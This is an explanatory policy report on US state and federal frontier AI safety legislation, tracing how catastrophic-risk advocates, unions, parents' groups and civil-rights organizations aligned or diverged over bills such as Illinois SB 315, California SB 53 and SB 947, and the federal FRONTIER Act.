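Illinois State Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, follows the definitions and thresholds of two existing laws, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act also bars local governments in Illinois from regulating AI.

The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly audit. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to check whether it complies with the law and its own safety framework, and must publish a redacted report. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect in 2027 and the audits start in 2028.

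An auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a policy group that had co-sponsored SB 53, made this point in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). He had helped shape the Illinois bill and called it a huge step forward, but he wanted outsiders to eventually judge whether a model was ready for release.

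*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) identifies the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Illinois's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans as the parties behind the May amendments to the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill and had hired lobbyists in the state capital. Edly-Allen's announcement (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*) quotes two outside supporters, Anthropic and the nonprofit Transparency Coalition.

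None of these accounts mentions a union, a parents' group or a civil-rights organization as a supporter or opponent. But some of these groups may have filed witness slips, the short forms people in Illinois use to register a position with a committee, without reporters noticing. The Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2026) shows only how members voted, 12 to 0 in favor. Present-harm advocates also had little time to organize. Senators announced the negotiated text on May 13 and passed it 52 to 5 eight days later, and the bill had cleared both houses by the end of the month.

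### The child-protection bill that lost out

Illinois considered a bill that would have joined the two causes. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes House Bill 4705, by Representative Daniel Didech, which combined similar rules for frontier developers with protections for children. Large AI companies would have had to report safety incidents involving children to the attorney general and keep a child protection plan for chatbots that minors were likely to use. The New York parents seem to have thought RAISE would provide something very close to this.

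Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version of Didech's bill before she switched to SB 315, and Didech became the House sponsor of SB 315. She attributed her change to "recommendations and red lines" from negotiations, without saying whose they were. They were probably not Anthropic's, since the company had supported Didech's bill. SB 315 was one of eight AI bills in a Senate package, so legislators could still address other harms separately, as Wiener had argued in California. A large parents' campaign would have had a definite goal in the negotiations, but there is no sign of such a campaign.

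### Compared with California

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is on record as shaping the text | Sponsors, including Encode and Economic Security California Action; companies; the governor's experts | Bill sponsors, AI companies, the governor | Secure AI Project, Anthropic, a state agency, Senate Republicans |
| When present-harm advocates joined | A few at the start, most near or after final passage | Encode by June 2025, most others on record after passage | None named |
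| Present-harms-first objection | Prominent in 2024, weaker in 2025 | Occasional and vague | Barely used |

Present-harm advocates helped with drafting only in California. Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading AI companies an early draft of RAISE in about October 2024 and another that December, before he introduced it. He described no similar consultation with unions or parents. But Gounardes had already passed measures to protect children online, so parents' groups had an ally who could speak for them when the bill was written.

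The bills in New York and Illinois also offered such groups less, since neither included anything like CalCompute. New York was already paying for Empire AI separately, so Bores and Gounardes did not need to put a public computing project in RAISE. Illinois copied only the safety rules from SB 53.

By the time of RAISE, opponents had largely stopped arguing that frontier AI bills neglect present harms. The groups in R Street's letter still contrasted the bill's "speculative benefits" with its real costs, and preferred rules on "specific misuse" of AI. This was a weaker version of what Lofgren had said about SB 1047, and it left out deepfakes, discrimination and lost jobs. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, complained that RAISE would "distract" from the companies' own efforts to find and reduce risks, rather than from present harms. NetChoice's *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the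 RAISE Act* gives five reasons for a veto, including a patchwork of state laws and the First Amendment, but does not list neglect of present harms.

In Illinois the dispute was almost entirely about audits. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testified for NetChoice that companies could not meet the audit requirement on the bill's timeline. At the same House hearing, industry groups mostly accepted the bill's goals but said that no system yet existed for certifying auditors, according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as "one of the most important issues"* (2026). Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a startup coalition, warned that audits would drain small companies, although the $500 million threshold exempts nearly all of them. Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, a Democrat, came closest to Lofgren's argument when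 she told Moore that the AI laws should "actually address the real harms that we're seeing in the world". She was asking for careful legislation and did not say that SB 315 failed to address those harms.

Supporters also had better answers than in 2024 to the charge that the risks were hypothetical. Wiener had had to rely mostly on forecasts that year, but Wisor could testify that three leading developers had found in their own evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Didech said the harms were no longer theoretical and cited an "AI-inspired" mass shooting and an attack on a municipal water utility that used AI. Neither example shows that a frontier model caused a catastrophe on the scale the law defines, but the water utility attack is the kind of attack the law is meant to prevent.

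The objection nearly disappeared in a state where no alliance with present-harm advocates is visible. New evidence about the models, two existing state laws, and support from OpenAI and Anthropic could have caused this without help from unions or parents. The California coalition may have contributed indirectly, since SB 315 is derived from a law that the coalition's members helped pass.

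## What did the fight over federal preemption do to the alliance?

Congress can preempt, or override, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to replace state AI laws with federal law or, at first, with almost nothing. These attempts gave present-harm and catastrophic-risk advocates a stronger common interest than any frontier AI bill had. One federal clause can void a state's laws on deepfakes, hiring software and frontier models together, so a group that cares about only one of those laws has reason to help defend all three, even if it doesn't share the other groups' fears.

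That common interest depends on how much the clause covers. If Congress exempts one camp's laws from preemption, or offers that camp a federal law it wants in exchange, the camp has less reason to keep fighting for the other's.

### The moratorium and the defense bill

In spring 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Encode opposed the moratorium mainly by pointing to present harms. In a statement, its vice president Adam Billen warned that Congress would expose people to "harms that are already happening", citing deepfake pornography and fraud. Encode also welcomed a letter in which 260 state lawmakers, led by a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota, raised concerns about scams against older people and children's safety online.

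This emphasis made sense even for a group sponsoring SB 53. Neither that bill nor the RAISE Act was law yet, so the state laws that Congress would have voided first were mostly about present harms. Catastrophic-risk advocates were defending the states' power to pass frontier laws later.

Unions sent their own letter to the Senate in June, which the AFL-CIO (2025), the country's largest union federation, posted online. They cited worker surveillance, firing by algorithm, manipulation of prices and wages, and deepfakes. TTD, the federation's transportation department, lists unions of teachers, musicians, flight attendants, stage workers and machinists among the signatories. Unions and Encode were thus making similar arguments in separate letters.

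Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then proposed a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. It also exempted some laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as they did not burden AI too heavily. The exemptions offered something to parents' groups and to performers, some of whom belong to AFL-CIO unions. But in a letter of June 30, the AFL-CIO (2025) called the compromise "dangerously worse" than the original and asked senators to strike the whole provision. They did so the next day by 99 to 1, a margin too large to credit to any single coalition.

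Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn, through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. On November 20 the AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to House members on behalf of its 64 unions, which represent nearly 15 million workers, and called the attempt "outrageous". Negotiators left preemption out of the text they released on December 7.

### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 four days later. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The administration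 could still sue states and withhold money from them, and there was no vote in Congress for advocates to influence.

Federal pressure in 2026 affected laws that mattered to both camps. Colorado had passed a law on discrimination by automated decision systems in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

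In Utah the target was HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that combined the two causes. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, and also a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate despite its child-protection provisions.

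Industry's case for preemption is that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The complaint about conflicting rules is more plausible for laws on chatbots or age checks than for frontier laws, because New York and Illinois copied much of their frontier laws from California's.

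### A frontier standard in exchange for state laws

By spring 2026 some catastrophic-risk advocates were also returning the support that unions had given to frontier bills. *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-oriented think tank, reproduces a letter on discrimination and lost rights at work. The institute led the letter with an AFL-CIO body and two other groups. The signatories wanted any federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. They asked for nothing on catastrophic risk, but the Future of Life Institute added its name after they had sent the letter.

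On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It proposed the kind of trade that could have split the alliance. Federal rules would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to licensed outside auditors. In return, Congress would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

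The proposed exchange of state laws for federal ones would affect the allies unequally. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document in which Trahan's office explains that the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws. Catastrophic-risk advocates would lose those laws but get similar federal ones. The draft would also void California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on marking AI-generated content. The voice actors' association NAVA asked Governor Newsom in 2024 to sign both AB 2013 and SB 1047. Under the draft, its members would lose the law closest to their own work, and Trahan's office named no federal replacement.

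Catastrophic-risk advocates still opposed the deal. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group often counted among AI safety organizations, called the preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said this did not justify overriding the states, whose laws did more on child safety and consumer protection. ARI (2026) also hosted a letter against the draft from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states, who cited harms to children, workers and artists.

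Steinhauser's group then signed the broadest of the opposition letters, sent to congressional leaders on June 18. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists nearly 140 signatories.

| Constituency | Some signatories of the June 18 letter |
|---|---|
| Unions | SEIU, AFSCME, American Federation of Teachers, Communications Workers of America |
| Civil rights and women's groups | UnidosUS, National Action Network, National Women's Law Center |
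| Children and parents | Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action, Design It For Us |
| Performers and artists | NAVA, Writers Guild of America West, Music Artists Coalition |
| Research on present harms | AI Now Institute, Data & Society |
| Catastrophic risk | Alliance for Secure AI |

Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53, also signed. Encode, ARI and the Future of Life Institute did not, and neither did SAG-AFTRA, NOW or the three large civil-rights organizations that were absent from the lists for the California bills. Some signatures may not represent the institution named. "Minnesota House of Representatives" and "Minnesota State Senate" are both listed, almost certainly because individual legislators entered their employer's name.

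In the letter, these groups listed children's suicides, sexual deepfakes and biased hiring alongside cyberattacks on infrastructure and chemical and biological weapons. Two institutes that study AI's social harms signed it, although critics in their field had called warnings about catastrophic risks a distraction in 2023. The evidence for the harms was still uneven. The groups cited lawsuits and an investigation of Meta for the injuries to children, and AI companies' testing policies for the weapons.

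The camps could share a letter because their main argument covered both sets of concerns. Supporters of the draft said that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI, but not how they develop it. The groups answered that companies use training to stop a model from explaining a bioweapon, and also to stop it from producing sexual images of children or showing racial bias in lending. Almost any rule about a model's behavior could therefore count as a rule about development. Critics of AB 1064, a California bill on children's chatbots, had complained that it would make companies change how they train their models.

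Courts might not have preempted that much. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the phrase "specifically regulating" relatively narrow, and the draft exempted generally applicable laws. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also thought a court would probably preempt more than the three frontier laws. The groups were more persuasive in arguing that an attorney general who faces years of costly litigation against a very rich company may drop a case the state would have won.

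But the camps objected to the draft in different ways. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions said "Hard no" and called the draft a giveaway to billionaires. Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", opposed it as written but considered it the best federal frontier framework yet proposed. He predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community, and some child-safety advocates, would support the bill or stop opposing it if its sponsors limited preemption to state frontier laws.

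### The FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

The sponsors tested his prediction on July 23, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. It keeps the draft's frontier rules and drops its provisions on workers and schools. Cosponsors include Scott Peters, one of the eight House Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 because it dealt with hypothetical risks.

The bill uses SB 53's computing threshold for frontier models and defines catastrophic risk in much the same way. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and the judgments about gains and losses are inferences from that summary.

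| Clause | Catastrophic-risk advocates | Present-harm advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions (Section 2) | Gain a federal definition that includes loss of control | Gain little, since only a single very large incident counts, as in SB 53 |
| Rules, frameworks and reports (Sections 3 and 4) | Gain minimum standards for frameworks, yearly compliance audits, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Gain little, though state attorneys general can enforce the rules |
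| Outside verifiers (Section 5) | Gain licensed bodies that continually judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough | Gain nothing specific |
| Emergency orders (Section 8) | Gain a federal power to halt a model's development, release or internal use | Gain the same protection from disasters as everyone else |
| Preemption (Section 9) | Lose state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, and the power to pass stronger ones | Keep laws on minors, on companies and people who use AI, and on states' own purchases |

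The exchange looks favorable on paper for catastrophic-risk advocates. Bullock says xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, which California has no realistic way to improve. The FRONTIER Act would let a new official in the Commerce Department set minimum requirements. Section 8 would also restore a weaker form of the ban on releasing dangerous models that SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act had contained. The commerce secretary could stop a model for up to 90 days at a time after finding that a catastrophe was imminent. A violation could cost $10 million a day.

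The timing is worse because state duties would end as soon as the bill became law, while the licensed verifiers might take years to appear, as Carson pointed out in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The bill's preemption would also be permanent, whereas the earlier draft's would have expired after three years. Carson also objected that developers would still be the first to decide whether to release a risky model, by weighing its benefits against its dangers. The bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive, because whistleblowing isn't one of the three subjects in Section 9, but a company could argue that they are part of the system Congress had replaced.

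Present-harm advocates would avoid most of the earlier draft's damage. AB 2013 would probably stand, because a summary of training data has little to do with catastrophic risk. A deepfake law aimed at people who make the images, or a hiring law aimed at employers, would probably stand too. Carson warned that loose drafting might still expose laws on AI's safety for patients and consumers to preemption.

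If Utah passed HB 286 after Congress had enacted the FRONTIER Act, the bill's child protection plans would probably survive preemption, while its frontier safety plans and incident reports would not. Parents would then have little reason to help defend the preempted provisions, and catastrophic-risk advocates with a stronger federal law might not put much effort into defending state chatbot laws from the next attack.

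### From joint opposition to joint support?

By early December 2026, the groups that had opposed preemption together had not jointly supported any federal frontier AI bill. Within a week of the FRONTIER Act's introduction, Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced in *What They're Saying* that a "broad coalition" was praising it. The people quoted came from nine organizations, mostly AI policy groups, research bodies and think tanks. None of the nine was a union, a parents' group or a civil-rights organization, and none had signed the June 18 letter. Trahan's office would surely have quoted the teachers' union or Common Sense Media if it could.

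Bullock's prediction was more accurate for his own side than for child-safety advocates. He now called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on audits, both stood to gain a good deal, but their approval was qualified. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the bill a step in the right direction with "some important issues" left, and the institute wanted state laws to remain in force until the federal replacements were ready.

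Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, was the clearest convert from outside AI safety. It had opposed the June draft because of the preemption clause, then called the July bill the best proposal so far for managing frontier models, according to *ICYMI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Narrower preemption could therefore win over a group with broader interests. But most present-harm advocates had no comparable reason to endorse the bill. It no longer threatened many of their laws, which gave them less reason to oppose it, but it offered them nothing new. Their absence from Trahan's list could mean continued opposition, indifference or relief.

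Two House committees received the bill in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no vote by September. In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses, starting in January. On November 19, Trahan published a new summary that changed Section 9 to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

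The unions had asked for a floor in the spring, and the broad coalition had asked for one in June. Their letters gave Trahan a formula that both camps had already accepted, but the election probably did more to make it possible, since she no longer needed as many Republican votes. The formula also leaves open the hard question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". If a state required faster incident reports than Congress but no audits, the law's supporters would call it more protective, and a developer's lawyers would disagree.

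Others would divide AI regulation between Congress and the states by subject. On November 22, the National Governors Association asked Congress to address national and international risks and leave states room to govern how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia, who wrote Utah's bill, similarly told a panel on December 1 that he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Each camp could accept that arrangement without the other's help. Under a federal floor, both would still have to defend state laws against the same companies, which would give them a reason to keep working together. Neither Fiefia nor Butler,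 who was on the same panel, expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

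## Did the alliance cost the present-harm side anything?

There is little evidence that the alliance hurt the present-harm side. Survey experiments have not shown that warnings about catastrophe make people care less about present harms. California's legislators also kept passing bills on deepfakes, children and work in the same sessions as frontier bills. Labor lost its main AI bill in 2025, two weeks after SB 53 became law, but won a narrower one in 2026. Present-harm advocates have more reason to complain that their allies did not return their support, because the best-known catastrophic-risk organizations are not on the State Senate's list of supporters for the 2026 bill.

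### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test the objection that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

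Three groups each read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

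In the first study, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. The third study found a similar rise for existential risk, but the rise for immediate harms was small enough to be chance. Its participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

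The second study found some evidence of distraction. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and after they corrected for that number, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In the larger third study, they found a slight rise instead, indistinguishable from zero. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study could have missed a real drop of up to about 0.2 points, but probably not one of 0.4.

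The paper's title is therefore a little firmer than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe in the text as no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes also qualified the claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A commentator on LessWrong went further, writing in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true".

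The experiments are good evidence of how readers respond over a few minutes. They can't show the effect of years of coverage, and Prolific's users are not a random sample of the public. More importantly for this question, participants rated each risk separately and could score them all highly, while a legislator with one staff member and a full calendar may have to choose between them.

For this reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a September review, still treats the question as contested. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential AI governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

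Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilized them least, while jobs and children mobilized them most. They did not test whether one worry displaces another. But if they are right, catastrophic-risk campaigners have a strong incentive to talk about children and jobs, even when their bills do little for either. The danger for present-harm advocates would then be that others use their grievances to sell a bill, not that talk of extinction draws attention away from them. The New York parents' letter may be an example, since it presented the RAISE Act as protection against chatbots that encourage self-harm, though the act offered little such protection.

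### From worry to hearing time

Arguing that a bill distracts legislators from present harms takes more steps than arguing that talk of existential risk distracts readers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, criticizes a version of the distraction argument in which such talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Either step can fail, since ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm, and more investment would not necessarily make anyone neglect bias. The equivalent argument about a legislature is that a frontier bill uses up something scarce, such as hearings or a governor's goodwill, and that bills on present harms fail for lack of it.

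Hearings do not seem to have been scarce in California. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) lists 15 bills the committee voted on at its July 16 hearing. They included SB 53, the frontier AI bill, which passed 10 to 0, and SB 7, a bill on software that disciplines and fires workers, which passed 9 to 4. Seven members voted for both. The California Federation of Labor Unions was campaigning for SB 7 and also had a representative speak for SB 53 that month. Because both bills were before the same committee on the same day, helping SB 53 probably took the federation only a minute of testimony.

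Other resources are harder to observe because they would not appear in a roll call. For example, a union's lobbyist can ask a governor for only so many favors, and legislative leaders may privately tell a group which of its bills will move.

### What became of Wiener's nine bills?

Senator Scott Wiener answered the charge that SB 1047 ignored present harms by listing nine other bills in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Five became law, and a federal court later struck down two of them.

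| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1836 | Digital replicas of dead people | Newsom signed it in September 2024 |
| AB 2355 | Disclosure of AI in political ads | Newsom signed it in September 2024 |
| SB 942 | Tools for detecting AI-generated content | Newsom signed it in September 2024; a later law moved its start from January to August 2026 |
| AB 2655 | Election deepfakes on large platforms | Newsom signed it in September 2024; a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 |
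| AB 2839 | Deceptive election communications | Newsom signed it in September 2024; a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 |
| AB 1856 | Sexual deepfakes | Did not pass |
| SB 933 | AI-generated child sexual abuse images | Did not pass |
| AB 3211 | Disclosure by chatbots | Did not pass |
| AB 2930 | Assessments of automated decision tools | Did not pass |

The two court losses were unrelated to frontier bills such as SB 1047. The judge held that AB 2655 conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, and that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment.

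Some of the failures are also less serious than they look, because other bills addressed the same problems. In September 2024 Newsom signed separate laws on AI-generated child abuse images and on sexual deepfakes. A year later he approved stronger penalties for deepfake pornography, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025). That article also describes AB 853, by Buffy Wicks, who also wrote AB 3211. AB 853 delayed SB 942 but required large websites, from 2027, to tell users what is known about the origin of AI-generated content.

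The present-harm side did lose AB 2930, the only bill on Wiener's list that dealt with discrimination. In August 2024 the Legislature shelved it and passed SB 1047, the very outcome that researchers of present harms had reason to fear. But nothing in the record links the two decisions. AB 2930 had its own opponents, and even Consumer Watchdog was lukewarm about it. Newsom then vetoed SB 1047, so California did not end up with a catastrophic-risk law in place of AB 2930.

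### The "No Robo Bosses" bills

None of the nine bills dealt with job loss, and only AB 2930 would have covered employers' use of AI. Unions pursued workplace rules through SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act." It passed the Assembly 45 to 17, four votes above the minimum, and the Senate 28 to 9 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB7*.

Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he agreed unregulated software could harm workers but called the bill's restrictions too broad. He objected to making businesses send notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and to limiting the use of customer ratings. He also wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules worked first. McNerney said he disagreed but would return with a new proposal in 2026.

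He did so with SB 947, which the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 947* (2026), compares the two bills, and National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) describes the final law.

| | SB 7 (vetoed in 2025) | SB 947 (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
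| Decisions covered | Nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion | Mainly discipline and firing |
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice | Before and after the employer uses the software | After a decision that relied mainly on the software |
| Customer ratings | Not allowed as the main input | Allowed |
| Human review | Required for discipline and firing | Required for discipline and firing |

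Legislators also narrowed SB 947 after McNerney introduced it. The version before the Senate in May 2026 let workers sue employers and obtain a copy of their last 12 months of data. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the amendments, shows that workers lost their own right to sue and that employees can now request only a description of their data. The amendments also removed the word "deactivation", which refers to an app cutting off a driver. Uber and Lyft had opposed the bill, and ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) notes that gig workers lost their protection.

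The federation still got the provision it had stressed most in its 2025 letter to Newsom. From July 2027, an employer that relies mainly on software to fire or discipline someone must have a human corroborate the result, and cannot act on it if the reviewer finds it inaccurate or misleading. The law also bars software that infers an employee's protected status, such as race or disability. It applies only at work and covers a small part of what AB 2930 would have covered. The Assembly approved the bill 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to Sen. McNerney's office.

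Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, along with other bills on AI at work. AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer a person's emotional state or to collect data from the nervous system, with an exception for safety.

SB 951, which the federation also sponsored, covers mass layoffs caused by AI or other automation. The employer's notice must state how many people are affected, which job functions it is automating and what type of technology it is using. Like SB 53, the bill requires companies to disclose information and leaves the public to respond, and nothing in SB 951 prevents the layoffs themselves.

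Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, said in a statement that the new laws "put workers first" (quoted in TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, 2026). That description was generous given how much the federation had conceded on SB 947, but Newsom had not let any bill of this kind become law the year before.

### Did SB 53 cost labor SB 7?

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later. The timing suggests he might have felt that one prominent AI law was enough for the year, and chosen the one that large companies minded less.

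The theory that SB 53 used up Governor Newsom's willingness to regulate AI does not fit well with his other decisions. On the day he vetoed SB 7, he signed SB 243 on companion chatbots, the deepfake pornography bill and AB 316, which stops developers from defending themselves in court by claiming that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Similarly, New York's Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as S7599, the bill on automated government decisions that the state's AFL-CIO had backed.

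Newsom also raised similar objections when he vetoed SB 1047 and SB 7, saying each time that the rules would cover basic or innocuous uses of AI. Both bills' authors came back the next year with a narrower bill, and he signed both. His reluctance to burden business explains this pattern without any competition between the two causes.

This evidence doesn't rule out a trade-off. Nobody can know what Newsom would have done with SB 7 if SB 53 had never reached him, and the bills differed in their costs, their opponents and the size of their majorities. The record also fits the opposite effect, in which alarm about frontier models helps every AI bill. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that he signed the worker laws while criticizing Trump for failing to pass federal AI rules at a time when industry leaders were warning of the technology's risks.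 But Newsom was about to leave office and had not ruled out running for president, so he had other reasons to please unions.

Better evidence would be a sponsor's account of dropping a present-harm bill to save a frontier bill, or a message in which a governor's office offered one bill in place of the other. The closest case is Illinois, where SB 315's sponsor gave up a bill that also protected children, but no present-harm group there is known to have given up anything in a trade.

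### Did catastrophic-risk groups return the favor?

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 947* (2026) lists 31 supporters as of May 14. Most are unions and labor councils, and a few are outside groups such as EFF, Oakland Privacy and TechEquity Action. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project are not on the list. Neither are Encode and Economic Security California Action, which sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Economic Security California Action's absence is the most surprising, because the bill fits its usual work on economic justice.

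However, a group's absence from these lists is poor evidence that it withheld support. SEIU California and the Iron Workers, which had supported both frontier bills, are not on the Senate's list for SB 947 either, and they are very unlikely to have objected to it. The Assembly committee's June list has only five names and omits the federation, although the same document identifies the federation as the bill's sponsor and quotes its letter. A catastrophic-risk group could have helped without registering its support, but there is no public sign that one did.

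Wiener voted for SB 947 in committee in April 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 951* (2026) records that he voted for SB 951 too. Every other Democrat on the committee did the same, so his votes are weak evidence of whether he was returning a favor to the unions.

Catastrophic-risk groups have given more support in Washington, where the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI each joined labor groups in a letter to Congress. Signing took little effort, but so did many of the endorsements that SB 1047 received after it had passed. Both camps stood to lose from federal preemption, whereas supporting SB 947 would have been closer to a favor, since a bill about firing workers does nothing to prevent a pandemic.

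Groups may hold back for innocent reasons. Encode's staff is tiny, and a group with no expertise in personnel software may add little to a campaign that the state's labor federation is already running. A group that needs Republican votes for frontier bills may also want to avoid labor disputes. All four votes against SB 7 in the Assembly privacy committee came from Republicans, one of whom voted for SB 53 the same day. But unions could answer that they signed despite having no expertise in bioweapons.

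### The advocates who stayed out

Some advocates and researchers declined to join because they thought catastrophic risk was the wrong subject. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes to dispute, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks and action to contain them. The critic Hanna later made much the same complaint about SB 1047.

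Most of those who stayed out took a less absolute position. The AI Now Institute's managing director gave SB 1047 a qualified welcome, and the institute later signed the June 2026 letter against the Great American AI Act. EFF had offered to support SB 1047 only if it was amended, but it backed SB 947 outright, though it may simply have found that bill better drafted.

The large civil-rights organizations are absent from the SB 1047 lists, but this is weak evidence that they considered catastrophic risk a distraction. The ACLU, the NAACP and the Leadership Conference are also missing from the Senate's list for SB 947, which deals directly with software that may discriminate against workers. They may have had other priorities in Sacramento, or worked on AI mostly in Washington and the courts.

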